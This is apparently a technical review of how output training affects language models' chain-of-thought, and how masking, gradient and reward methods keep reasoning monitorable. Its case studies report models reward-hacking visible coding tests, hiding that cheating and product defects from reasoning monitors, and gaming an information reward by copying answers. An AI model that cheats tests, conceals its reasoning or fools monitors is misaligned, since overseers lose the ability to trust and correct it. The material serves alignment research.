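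The model may have begun writing something like a training answer inside the reasoning block and stopped where such an answer would stop. That would be a clear case of parametric spillover, in which habits from the output appear in the reasoning. But a further experiment suggests this isn't the full explanation. Twist and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write short reasoning summaries for the training questions and trained on those too. The summaries came with closing tags, and the other three models then produced valid reasoning on at least 98% of chemistry questions. Olmo got worse, and its rate of valid reasoning on math fell to 22%, again because it stopped early. The researchers suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with later supervised training, though they didn't test this.

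Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with the same model by using its own reasoning. In their method, one copy of the model is given the question and an example answer, while a second copy gets only the question. The second copy generates a full response, including the reasoning, and training moves its token probabilities toward the first copy's. Responses then averaged 4,180 tokens, close to the original length, and medical accuracy rose to 43.7%. The method avoids teaching the model another system's style of reasoning, but it puts a training signal on every token of the chain of thought, so a developer who wants to leave the reasoning alone couldn't use it.

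The answer-only runs could also understate the spillover from output-only reinforcement learning, because the reasoning block before each training answer was empty. Training therefore had no reasoning to affect through the attention path from the output, and the runs tested only the effect of changing the weights to produce different answers.

They also trained the models to answer well without reasoning first. After such training, a model might still write valid reasoning but depend on it less. A count of valid blocks can't detect this change, but the paraphrasing and necessity tests that Liu and colleagues proposed could.

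### Two smaller cases

Two papers on other subjects report that a model lost its reasoning as a side effect of training. *OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to rank the stories of a steel building frame by how much each would deform, based on a description of the frame. The training answers contained only the rankings. When the researchers then switched on the model's reasoning, every response hit the token limit before the reasoning block closed.

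They fixed this by fine-tuning on about 4,000 short, automatically written explanations. The model then finished its reasoning in about 170 tokens. But with reasoning switched off, its accuracy at naming the story that deforms most fell from 74.7% to 67.3%, and switching reasoning on gave no significant improvement.

The 100% failure rate is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues give no rate for the original model in their account of the failure. When they later trained the model with reasoning on, they capped responses at 768 tokens, and Qwen3-8B often reasons for much longer than that. If they used a similar cap in this test, the original model might have failed too.

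The other case includes the comparison that the first lacks. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-14B to judge whether an AI tutor had noticed a student's mistake, with the labels "Yes", "No" and "To some extent". They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
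| Before training | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| After LoRA training on labels | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Reasoning lowered the original model's score slightly, but it lowered the trained model's score much more, to 0.22. The same thing happened on three related judgments, such as whether the tutor gave useful guidance. Bhalerao and colleagues found that the trained model's responses contained an empty reasoning block followed by an attempt to solve the student's math problem, with no label. The drop therefore mostly reflects the model's failure to do the requested task rather than worse judgment.

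Adding 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data brought the reasoning-enabled score back to 0.72. Those examples were new tutor replies with labels, so the recovery shows that the model was giving labels again, but not whether the reasoning block was still empty.

Neither paper specifies what the reasoning region of its training examples contained. If it contained an unmasked empty block, direct supervision could have caused both failures, just as it emptied Qwen3-8B's reasoning on chemistry. The failures show that the problem occurs outside experiments designed to find it, but they can't count as evidence of spillover.

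### Step size, training length and rank

Twist and colleagues repeated their unmasked training at half and at twice their usual learning rate. The lower rate generally preserved reasoning for longer, but the models also learned less chemistry. At the higher rate, reasoning disappeared faster. Qwen3-8B's reasoning on chemistry collapsed quickly at all three rates, so halving the rate was not an adequate replacement for masking in that model.

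Research on forgetting in general is consistent with this. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting above a critical learning rate. Most of the damage appears in tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a math solution, while other benchmarks are fairly stable. Chain-of-thought reasoning also requires the model to write at length, so it is probably among the more fragile abilities.

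Training length mattered most for Olmo. In the run with no block, 83% of its math responses still had valid reasoning at the checkpoint where its chemistry accuracy peaked. By step 2,000, that share had fallen to 45% and chemistry accuracy had dropped from 29.3% to 19.9%. Stopping at the peak would have kept both higher. It wouldn't have helped Qwen3-8B, which had no valid reasoning left on chemistry when its accuracy peaked.

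The best evidence on rank comes from safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, compared training all the weights with training a LoRA adapter. Full training made three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models safer but less accurate at math, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe and left their accuracy close to the original. Rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to achieve this, and higher ranks did no better overall.

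Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a linear model in which LoRA's damage to the original ability is at most about

C · Δ / D

Here Δ is how far the adapter's rank exceeds what the new task needs, D measures how many directions in the weights the original ability is spread over, and C is the loss of a model that always predicts zero. Suppose refusing needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, so Δ is 15. If D is 118.5, the bound is about 13% of C. If D is 15.5, the bound is 97% of C, which is hardly any protection. They argue that reasoning is a complex ability with a large D. However, the derivation assumes that the two tasks' inputs carry their signals in perpendicular directions, which is plausible for refusals and math problems but much less so for the reasoning and the answer to a single question.

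This study doesn't test answer-only training either. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the reasoning region of every example in the refusal data contains the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" The adapter therefore learned a very short chain of thought for harmful requests. The researchers then checked that the model could still solve ordinary problems.

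A low adapter rank doesn't protect reasoning when the loss targets it, since Qwen3-8B lost all its reasoning on chemistry with a rank-16 adapter. It is still unknown how rank affects true spillover. Testing this would require varying the rank with an answer-only loss and counting the valid reasoning, preferably in Olmo, where there is spillover to reduce. Using separate adapters for reasoning and answers would be a different remedy.

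Developers can also preserve a model's reasoning by mixing in examples that contain reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* trained models on examples with and without reasoning so that a user can switch it on or off.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that as the amount of training data grew, accuracy and response length stayed roughly stable with reasoning on, while responses with reasoning off became much shorter. This is another way to preserve reasoning, but it does not leave the chain of thought untrained, because the examples with reasoning train it directly.

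### Valid reasoning can still leave things out

Twist and colleagues designed their measure to detect whether reasoning is present, and they warn against treating a valid block as trustworthy. In one case, they also used GPT-5-mini to grade Qwen3-8B's valid chains of thought on math problems, 100 from before the chemistry training and 100 from after it. It judged 94% and 92% of them correct, respectively.

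A chain of thought can be correct and still omit relevant information. The later reasoning in the rigged puzzle, for example, would have passed the validity test despite its omissions. The models had nothing to conceal in their chemistry answers, so even a perfect reading of their reasoning couldn't show whether concealment in the output spreads to the chain of thought.

A researcher could test that with the answer-only format by writing questions that contain a hint, pairing them with answers that use the hint without mentioning it, and training on the answer tokens alone. If the model then acknowledged hints in its reasoning less often than a copy trained on answers that do mention them, shared weights would be the likely explanation, since this training involves no reward.

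## Masking gradients by token

The answer-only fine-tuning runs left the reasoning out of the loss, and three of the four models went on reasoning about as often as before. Developers can take the same precaution in reinforcement learning by computing the reward from the output and then training only the output's tokens on it. This adds one factor per token to the policy gradient:

g = E[ Σ_t m_t · A · ∇log π_θ(token t | text so far) ]

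A is the attempt's advantage, and m_t is a mask that equals 0 for tokens in the chain of thought and 1 for tokens in the output. Researchers have also reversed the mask to concentrate training on the reasoning.

### What a token mask leaves in place

Masking the reasoning ends conditional spillover but not parametric spillover, because training on the output still changes the shared weights.

In *MCPDisCo*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call external tools, using two rewards with token masks that don't overlap. One reward scored the relevance and coherence of the reasoning and applied only to reasoning tokens. The other scored tool calls and final answers and applied only to those tokens. They note that the two abilities still aren't independent, because the model writes each tool call with its reasoning in view and uses the same parameters for both, so they also adjusted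 the two gradients whenever they conflicted.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems without an answer key and left the tokens of the final answer out of the gradient. They rewarded each attempt according to how many attempts in its group reached the same answer. In earlier methods of this kind, models learned to favor popular answers whatever the question, until they gave the same answer across whole batches. With the answer tokens masked, training stayed stable. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.25% across nine benchmarks, close to the 43.90% it reached when trained with a real answer key.

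Masking the answer applies the full reward to the reasoning. If the reward penalized admitting something in the output, this mask would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted candid reasoning, because training could reduce the penalty only by changing the reasoning.

### Reasoning that shrank behind a mask

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, masked the reasoning, citing the warning by Korbak and colleagues that rewards on outputs can still put pressure on the chain of thought. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, trained the 4B version of Gemma-4 to argue moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*. For each prompt the model wrote eight responses, each with a chain of thought and a visible answer. It then acted as its own judge and compared the arguments in pairs. The reward for response i was

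r_i = s_i − 0.30 · (|y_i| − μ) / σ

where s_i is the argument's strength as estimated from the comparisons, |y_i| is its length in tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in its group. The second term discourages responses that are longer than the others in their group.

In the main run, the policy gradient covered only the visible answers. A comparison run removed the mask.

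| Change over training | Reasoning masked | No mask |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | −32% (392 to 265 words) | +47% |
| Length of answer | +38% (780 to 1,078 words) | +17% |
| Word overlap between the two | −35% | +4% |

The reward can't easily explain why the masked reasoning got shorter. In both runs, responses with longer reasoning tended to earn slightly higher rewards than others in their group. The reasoning grew without the mask, as expected, but shrank when the mask kept training from directly reinforcing longer reasoning. The most likely cause is that updates for the answers changed the shared weights. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also consider the result consistent with feedback spillover.

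This spillover differs from the one in the puzzle experiments, where the reasoning lost the same words as the output. Here the answers got longer and the reasoning got shorter, which corresponds to a negative coefficient m in the toy model with one shared parameter. The model may have learned to start arguing sooner and to do in its answer some of the work it used to do in its reasoning.

Each configuration was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the contrast. However, a third run, which used synthetic dilemmas and kept the mask, also showed shorter reasoning and less overlap on its second pass through the data. Two masked runs therefore support the direction of the change, but there is only one unmasked run to compare them with.

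Removing the mask also extended the length penalty from the answers alone to both the answers and the reasoning. This change should have made the reasoning shorter, so it can't explain why the reasoning grew, but it may explain part of the difference in answer length.

The masked reasoning also received some direct training. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 discouraged the model from drifting away from the original Gemma-4, and it applied to every token, including the reasoning. This probably reduced how much the reasoning changed.

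It is harder to interpret why overlap fell than why length did. Reasoning that is a third shorter has fewer words for the answer to repeat, so overlap could fall even if the model used its reasoning as before. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, but they worry that masking could separate the stated justification from the verdict.

The shortening also depended on the task. On posts asking for everyday advice, which were not part of the training, the masked model wrote an average of 343 words of reasoning, compared with about 367 for the original model. On fables, it wrote 400 words, slightly more than the unmasked model's 388.

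Training changed the model's judgments as well as its reasoning, although the policy gradient covered neither. After training, the model failed to pick a consistent winner in 47.3% of pairs of human-written arguments, up from 33.5%. When it did pick one, it agreed with human raters as often as before.

A cleaner experiment would apply the same length penalty in both runs, leave the reasoning out of the KL term, and repeat each run with several seeds. To test whether masking keeps the reasoning candid, it would also have to penalize the model for admitting something in its output. This study rewarded good arguments, which gave the model no particular incentive to hide anything.

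### Updating the weights only at reasoning positions

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, started from a different problem. A model can take its answer directly from something in the prompt, such as a hint, and write reasoning that never mentions it. They wanted training to favor answers that depend on the prompt only through the chain of thought. Their methods change how training computes the update, but not the sampled attempts or the rewards.

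Two of the methods act on attention. When a transformer processes position i, it computes a score z_ij for each earlier position j, and a higher score makes position i read more from position j. The **update mask** sets

z_ij ← −∞ for every answer position i and prompt position j

which reduces the attention to zero. During the update, the answer tokens therefore can't read the prompt directly. But the model could read it when it generated the attempt, so the update is computed for a slightly different network from the one that wrote the text.

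The **gradient mask** avoids this mismatch. It replaces each score with

z̃_ij = sg(G_ij · z_ij) + (1 − G_ij) · z_ij

where G_ij is 1 if i is in the answer and j is in the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The function sg, for "stop gradient", leaves a number unchanged but blocks the gradient through it. The answer can still read the prompt during the update, but training can't directly strengthen the links it reads through.

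The third method, the **CoT-only gradient**, acts on the weights. A linear layer normally computes XW + b, where X has one row for each position in the text and W is a weight matrix. Jia and colleagues write it as

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) · sg(W) + b

where m is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies each row by its mask value. The result is the same as before, but W receives a gradient only from the reasoning positions.

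This is easy to confuse with token masking. A token mask chooses which tokens' losses count, whereas the CoT-only gradient chooses where in the text the weights can learn from those losses. The thought experiment by Wu and colleagues, which gives every position its own copy of the weights, makes the difference clear:

| Weights at | Loss from | Ordinary training | Reasoning tokens masked | CoT-only gradient |
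|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning positions | Reasoning tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasoning positions | Output tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output positions | Output tokens | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is the attention path, which neither method blocks. In a real model, the copies are all the same weights, so any gradients a method keeps are added into one update that affects both the chain of thought and the final answer.

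The CoT-only gradient removes one source of parametric spillover (third row). But it keeps the effect in the first row, where the reward directly trains the reasoning, so it can't protect the reasoning from an output reward in the way a developer who masks the reasoning would want.

### Hints, lookup tables and unfamiliar hints

Jia and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy leveled off near 75%, about what a model would get by always copying the guess. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often, and its reasoning rarely contained the guessed number.

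All their methods made the number appear more often in the reasoning. This is a rough measure of honesty, because a model that solved the problem correctly would also write the number whenever the guess was right. The researchers therefore changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how much each change affected the answer. With ordinary training, the answer came to depend mostly on the number in the prompt. With the update mask, the gradient mask and the CoT-only gradient, it depended on the number in the reasoning about as much as the one in the prompt, or more. The CoT-only gradient also gave clearly higher accuracy when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have made the model rely less on the hint as well as mention it more.

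The second task was to repair faulty code, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned to cheat with a lookup table of the test inputs and their expected results. Under every method, it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

With ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed the cheating and described generic debugging instead. The gradient mask failed in the same way. The lookup table appeared in the reasoning much more often with the update mask, the CoT-only gradient, and FACT, a fourth method that disturbs the network's representation of the prompt during the update. The CoT-only gradient gave the most stable results, and a second language model that read the reasoning classified nearly all the cheating as disclosed. The pattern was the same in a 12-billion-parameter model.

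The gradient mask may have failed because a pretrained model can already copy text from its prompt. The mask stopped training from strengthening the answer's attention to the prompt, but the model didn't need stronger attention to fill a lookup table with the test cases, and the rest of the network could still learn to write one. This explanation is untested, but it fits the success of the update mask. When the answer tokens can't read the prompt during the update, the model can predict the test cases well only if they are in the reasoning.

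In these examples, "disclosure" usually means that the model drafted the lookup table before writing the final version, not necessarily that it said it was cheating. A monitor could still catch this, but a draft is useful to the model and an admission isn't, and the output penalties in the puzzle experiments removed statements the model didn't need.

The code results also show how hard it is to confine training to one part of a response. With the CoT-only gradient, the answer tokens contributed no gradient, yet the model's answers came to pass almost every visible test. Some of this improvement must have come from the model copying code out of its reasoning, and some may have come from shared weights, but the experiment can't separate the two.

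For the third test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 math problems, without any hints. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They compared only ordinary training and the CoT-only gradient, because the two attention masks take too much compute on long responses. The compute they need grows with the square of the text's length, and they don't work with the fast attention software developers normally use.

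Accuracy without hints was the same for both methods, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. But as training went on, the ordinary model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. When the model trained with the CoT-only gradient followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time. This is the most encouraging of the three results, since the model had never seen a hint in training and couldn't have learned a habit of repeating them.

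However, none of these rewards penalized disclosure. If one did, the CoT-only gradient would discourage disclosure in the reasoning, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It might do so more effectively, because only reasoning tokens would contribute to the weight updates. The method concentrates training on the reasoning, so its effect depends on what the reward encourages.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

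Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and give the reasoning a reward of its own. Their method rewards mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does. For each prompt the model writes n attempts, and the reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1 / |o_i|) · [ log π(o_i | x, c_i) − log( (1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, c_k) ) ]

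where c_i is its chain of thought, o_i its output and |o_i| the output's length. The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning. The second uses the average probability of the same output after each chain of thought in the group. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four chains of thought, the reward would be zero.

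Calculating this reward requires no answer key or monitor. To focus on the least informative reasoning, Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of its group, so making an already informative chain of thought more informative earns no extra reward.

A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase in the reasoning signals a particular output. To discourage that, they limit how much the output probabilities after a given chain of thought may differ from those of the original model. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence:

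D = E_{o ~ π_ref}[ (π_θ(o | x, c) / π_ref(o | x, c))² ] − 1

Here π_ref is the original model. If only two outputs were possible and training moved their probabilities from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2, D would be about 0.67. The full objective is

[ R − β · (D − ε) ] / (1 + β)

where R is the reward for informative reasoning, ε is the allowed divergence, and β rises automatically when D goes over that limit. Two token masks divide the work: the gradient of R applies only to the reasoning tokens, and the gradient of D only to the output tokens.

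Both objectives still update the same weights, so training the reasoning could change how the model writes its output after a given chain of thought. The divergence term is partly meant to counteract this. Like the drift penalty that Lee and colleagues used, it applies a loss to the behavior the researchers want to preserve.

### Recovering hidden cheating

In the first test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible coding tests while fooling a monitor that read its reasoning. They then applied their method to the resulting model, without rewarding correct code. The table shows results on 192 new problems, with standard errors across runs. A hack is code that passes the visible tests but fails the full set.

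| Training | Hacks (%) | Passes all tests (%) | Hacks flagged (%) | Other attempts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward, ε = 0.2 | 43.9 ± 1.3 | 38.2 ± 1.4 | 26.6 ± 5.3 | 4.3 ± 0.4 |
| Information reward, ε = 0.4 | 26.6 ± 2.9 | 48.6 ± 1.6 | 37.4 ± 7.2 | 3.9 ± 0.8 |
| Information reward, ε = 0.5 | 20.5 ± 7.5 | 30.4 ± 12.1 | 40.5 ± 8.2 | 14.9 ± 9.6 |
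| Information reward, ε = 1.0 | 32.8 ± 12.1 | 38.5 ± 6.4 | 54.5 ± 13.7 | 11.8 ± 5.1 |
| Information reward, no limit | 10.7 ± 7.5 | 20.7 ± 12.0 | 54.5 ± 4.5 | 20.1 ± 8.5 |

The researchers chose ε = 0.4 from measurements during training, before they ran this evaluation. At that setting, the model hacked much less and solved over four times as many problems. The monitor raised few false alarms but still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Without a limit on divergence, hacks became even rarer, but mostly because the code got worse, and only about 31% of attempts passed even the visible tests. Results varied widely between runs once ε reached 0.5, so the method seems sensitive to ε.

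To find out where the improvement came from, they had the models from before and after recovery each write code from their own reasoning and from the other's. Working from the recovered model's reasoning, the earlier model got 47.6% of its solutions correct and the recovered model got 48.2%. Working from the earlier model's reasoning, they got 12.0% and 10.8%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from better reasoning.

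This is one of the few experiments that separate the effect of different reasoning from the effect of different weights. With the reasoning held fixed, the change in weights altered the success rate by only 0.6 ± 1.1 percentage points. But the divergence limit was meant to keep that effect small. In runs without the limit, the change was −3.4 ± 7.3 points, too uncertain to show how large the effect would be. The experiment also measured how training on reasoning affects outputs, whereas feedback spillover is the effect that training on outputs has on reasoning. Researchers could use the same design to measure spillover by comparing the reasoning of two models before either writes an output.

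The method also worked on GPT-OSS-120B after fine-tuning on synthetic documents had taught it to hide product defects from customers and keep its plans out of its reasoning. The model denied a known defect in 55.6% of cases before recovery and 24.5% after. The share of denials that a monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The answers became much more honest even though the information reward applied only to reasoning tokens.

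### Undoing compression

Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly by penalizing long responses whenever every attempt at a question was correct. They then tried to restore the information that the shorter reasoning had lost. The penalty covered the length of the reasoning as well as the answer, so the loss came from direct pressure on the reasoning rather than spillover from the answer.

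The monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 4, is the geometric mean of the coverage and legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues introduced. The table gives this score, with the median reasoning length in tokens in parentheses. Recovery started from the model after 200 steps of compression and used ε = 1.

| Test | Original | 100 steps of compression | 200 steps | 200 steps, then recovery |
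|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 (881) | 3.617 (367) | 3.480 (261) | 3.657 (384) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 (258) | 3.910 (115) | 3.872 (89) | 3.908 (119) |
| AIME (math) | 3.869 (2,646) | 3.734 (1,583) | 3.628 (1,255) | 3.685 (1,637) |

On GPQA-Diamond, recovery restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. It restored 42.4% and kept 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, and restored 23.6% and kept 72.5% on AIME.

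These figures look less impressive when compared with those of the model from halfway through compression, whose reasoning was about as long as the recovered model's. The halfway model scored 0.04 lower on GPQA-Diamond, about the same on MMLU-Pro and 0.05 higher on AIME. A developer could therefore have gotten much of the benefit by stopping compression earlier. The recovered model was somewhat more accurate on AIME (64.2% against 60.8%) and about equally accurate on the other two tests.

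Some of the recovery comes from longer reasoning, which has more room for the steps a reader needs. The coding results are better evidence for the method, because the model had learned to conceal something in those tasks, and a longer chain of thought wouldn't necessarily have revealed it.

### The risks of training the reasoning

Maximizing information about the output doesn't guarantee that a monitor will learn what it needs. In the paper that introduced this reward, Anwar and colleagues split the information into two parts:

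I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property the monitor is meant to predict, such as whether code is a hack. The reward increases the left side, but all of that increase could be in the second term on the right. For example, the reasoning could reveal more about the code's variable names and nothing more about whether the code cheats.

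A model could also raise the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In a test of this, GPT-OSS-120B was trained on science questions and told in the prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. With a second prompt, which described how the reward was calculated and how to exploit it, the share was 26.0%. A language-model judge found an explicit attempt to game the reward in only about 1% of responses, and legibility stayed high. But the increase in copying suggests that a model aware of the reward may adapt to it without saying so.

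Leaving the reasoning out of the reward also has risks. In the same paper, two models trained only on an imperfect task reward learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat in the output. One worked on math problems whose grader also accepted any negative number, and the other translated theorems into a formal language. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply for both, even though training had not penalized the reasoning. Adding the information reward kept the monitor much more accurate, even when training also rewarded the models for fooling it.

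Such training might also teach a model to control what its reasoning reveals. Anwar and colleagues tested this by asking the compressed GPT-OSS-120B to follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought. After adjusting for length, they found that it complied 6.1% of the time before recovery and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on ε. This is reassuring for this model, but the test measures obedience to explicit instructions, not a learned tendency to conceal.

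To keep output training from changing the reasoning, a developer could reverse Anwar and colleagues' arrangement, applying the task reward to the output tokens and a divergence limit to the reasoning tokens. The KL term in the moral-argument study was a weak version of this, and the reasoning still shrank by a third. A tighter limit would keep the reasoning closer to the original, but it would also keep the model from learning to reason better, which is usually the main purpose of reinforcement learning.

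## Projecting or routing gradients to protect the reasoning

A divergence limit lets the output's update change the shared weights, then pulls the reasoning back toward where it was. A developer could instead alter the update before applying it, so that it never changes the reasoning. Although PCGrad removes the part of one objective's gradient that harms another, it is poorly suited to this task, and some related methods suit it better. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on reasoning and output tokens. The experiments all concern other pairs of objectives, so conclusions about this case rest only on algebra and the toy model with one shared parameter.

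Assume that a token mask already keeps the reward off the reasoning tokens, which leaves only parametric spillover to prevent.

### The missing second loss

Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad for tasks that each have their own loss. Output-only training applies no loss to the reasoning, so PCGrad has no reasoning gradient to compare with the output's gradient.

A developer could supply a loss on the chain of thought, for example by sampling chains of thought from the model and treating them as text to imitate. But ∇log p(c | x) averages to zero over the model's own samples, so this loss has no gradient apart from sampling noise.

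The KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model is a better choice, because it measures the drift that the developer wants to prevent. At the start of training, though, the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. PCGrad projects nothing, and the first step goes through whole. Once training has moved the weights by D, the gradient of the divergence is roughly FD, where F is the Fisher matrix of the reasoning tokens, and another step in the same direction conflicts with it. Even if the next step d is exactly perpendicular to FD, the drift becomes

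½(D + d)ᵀF(D + d) = ½DᵀFD + ½dᵀFd

so each step still adds its own drift. A hundred equal steps in one direction would produce 10,000 times the drift of a single step, and a hundred steps under this constraint would produce 100 times as much. That is a large saving, but the reasoning keeps moving.

PCGrad also projects in both directions, so when the gradients conflict, it trims the divergence gradient too. This removes the part that would have undone the spillover by opposing the output's update.

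### Gradients that agree

A developer could store chains of thought in which the model admits to guessing, and use their negative log-likelihood as PCGrad's second loss. If an output penalty would make those admissions rarer, its gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient of the second loss, and PCGrad removes the conflicting component. This protects only the kinds of reasoning the developer thought to store. It also trains the reasoning directly, because PCGrad adds both gradients to the update.

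Suppose the stored examples are ordinary, fairly confident chains of thought, and the reward favors confident-sounding answers. The update from the output reward also makes the stored examples more likely, so the two gradients don't conflict. PCGrad therefore leaves the update unchanged, and the reasoning drifts toward confidence. Preventing this would require a projection that blocks movement in either direction along the stored examples' gradient.

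### What the optimizer does to a projection

In the toy model, blocking both directions means subtracting the part of the output logit's gradient that lies along the reasoning logit's gradient, (1, 0, k). The resulting update doesn't change the reasoning logit, because a rises just enough to offset the fall in s. At k = 1 the projected gradient is (−0.5, 1, 0.5), and each step moves the output logit three quarters as far as it would without the projection.

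Adam moves a, b and s by equal amounts, so the changes in a and s no longer cancel unless k is 1. The table shows the probability that the reasoning mentions the fact after training has cut the probability that the output mentions it from 0.90 to 0.10. Before training, the probability for the reasoning was also 0.90.

| k | No projection, plain steps | Projection, plain steps | Projection, then Adam |
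|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Its momentum, rescaling and weight decay can all turn the step away from the projected direction. Projecting the optimizer's finished step instead of the gradient would restore 0.90 in every row of the toy model.

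In a real network, even that holds only to first order, because the gradient of the reasoning changes along the step. The error grows with the square of the step's length.

### Protecting one objective and not the other

One-sided projection trims only one of the two gradients, whereas PCGrad trims both. It comes from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that keeps some examples from old tasks and computes one reference gradient on a random batch of them. If the new task's gradient conflicts with the reference gradient, A-GEM trims the new gradient as PCGrad would. It never adds the reference gradient to the update, so the old examples limit training without contributing to it. That suits a developer who wants to leave the reasoning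 untrained. But A-GEM lets agreeing gradients through so that old tasks can improve. It also protects only the average across old examples, whereas an earlier method, GEM, gave every old task its own constraint but required much more computation. Under A-GEM, a model could stop admitting shortcuts on some prompts and admit them more on others without violating the constraint.

CORD applies the same projection to language models trained on two objectives at once. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained agents with both reinforcement learning on task success and distillation, in which the agent learns from a copy of itself that has written advice in its prompt. The two gradients conflicted in 48.2% of the 2,741 batches in one log. CORD leaves the protected gradient intact and projects the other, either at every step or only when the two conflict. The table gives success rates for a 3-billion-parameter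 Qwen model in WebShop, a simulated online store. λ is the weight on distillation.

| Projection | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.75% | 56.75% |
| Protect reinforcement learning, on conflict | 59.35% | 61.85% |
| Protect reinforcement learning, always | 62.65% | 61.25% |
| Protect distillation, on conflict | 58.35% | 61.90% |
| Protect distillation, always | 38.90% | 62.10% |
| PCGrad | 63.10% | 58.85% |

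Each configuration had one training run, so the small differences mean little. The 38.90% is harder to dismiss. Always protecting distillation removes the component of the reinforcement learning gradient along the distillation gradient, whatever λ is, and then adds back only λ times the distillation gradient. When λ is tiny, anything both objectives would have taught gets almost no training. A developer protecting untrained reasoning would add nothing back, which amounts to setting λ to zero. Still, the rule gave the best score in the other column, so the 38.90% could be the result of one bad run.

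When it projected gradients only if they conflicted, CORD raised success rates for all three training recipes on a set of household tasks, by 1.5 to 15.9 points, and for two of the three on WebShop. Success rates don't show whether the behavior trained by the protected objective stayed the same.

### Staying perpendicular to many directions

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store gradients of the network's raw outputs on old examples after each task and make every later update perpendicular to all of them. This removes any component of the update along the stored gradients, whether positive or negative. They don't store gradients of the loss because these nearly vanish on examples that the network already fits well. The gradient of the KL divergence is also zero at the start of training, and using output gradients avoids that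 problem. For a reasoning model, the stored vectors would be gradients of log p(c | x) for individual chains of thought, which are not zero even though their average is.

The method was tested on a small network that classified handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each of five tasks and 200 gradients stored. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for a network trained on all the tasks together. Large learning rates made the method worse, as expected, because its guarantee holds only to first order.

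Storage is the main obstacle. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of 200 chains of thought takes 3.2 TB, and that many chains are a tiny sample of what a model might write. *SketchOGD* (2023) covers ways to compress the stored gradients, including an earlier method that keeps only their top principal components.

For gradients of log p(c | x), those components are the leading directions of the Fisher matrix, the ones along which a step changes the reasoning most. Let the columns of V be the top r directions, each of length one. The projected step is

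d̃ = d − VVᵀd

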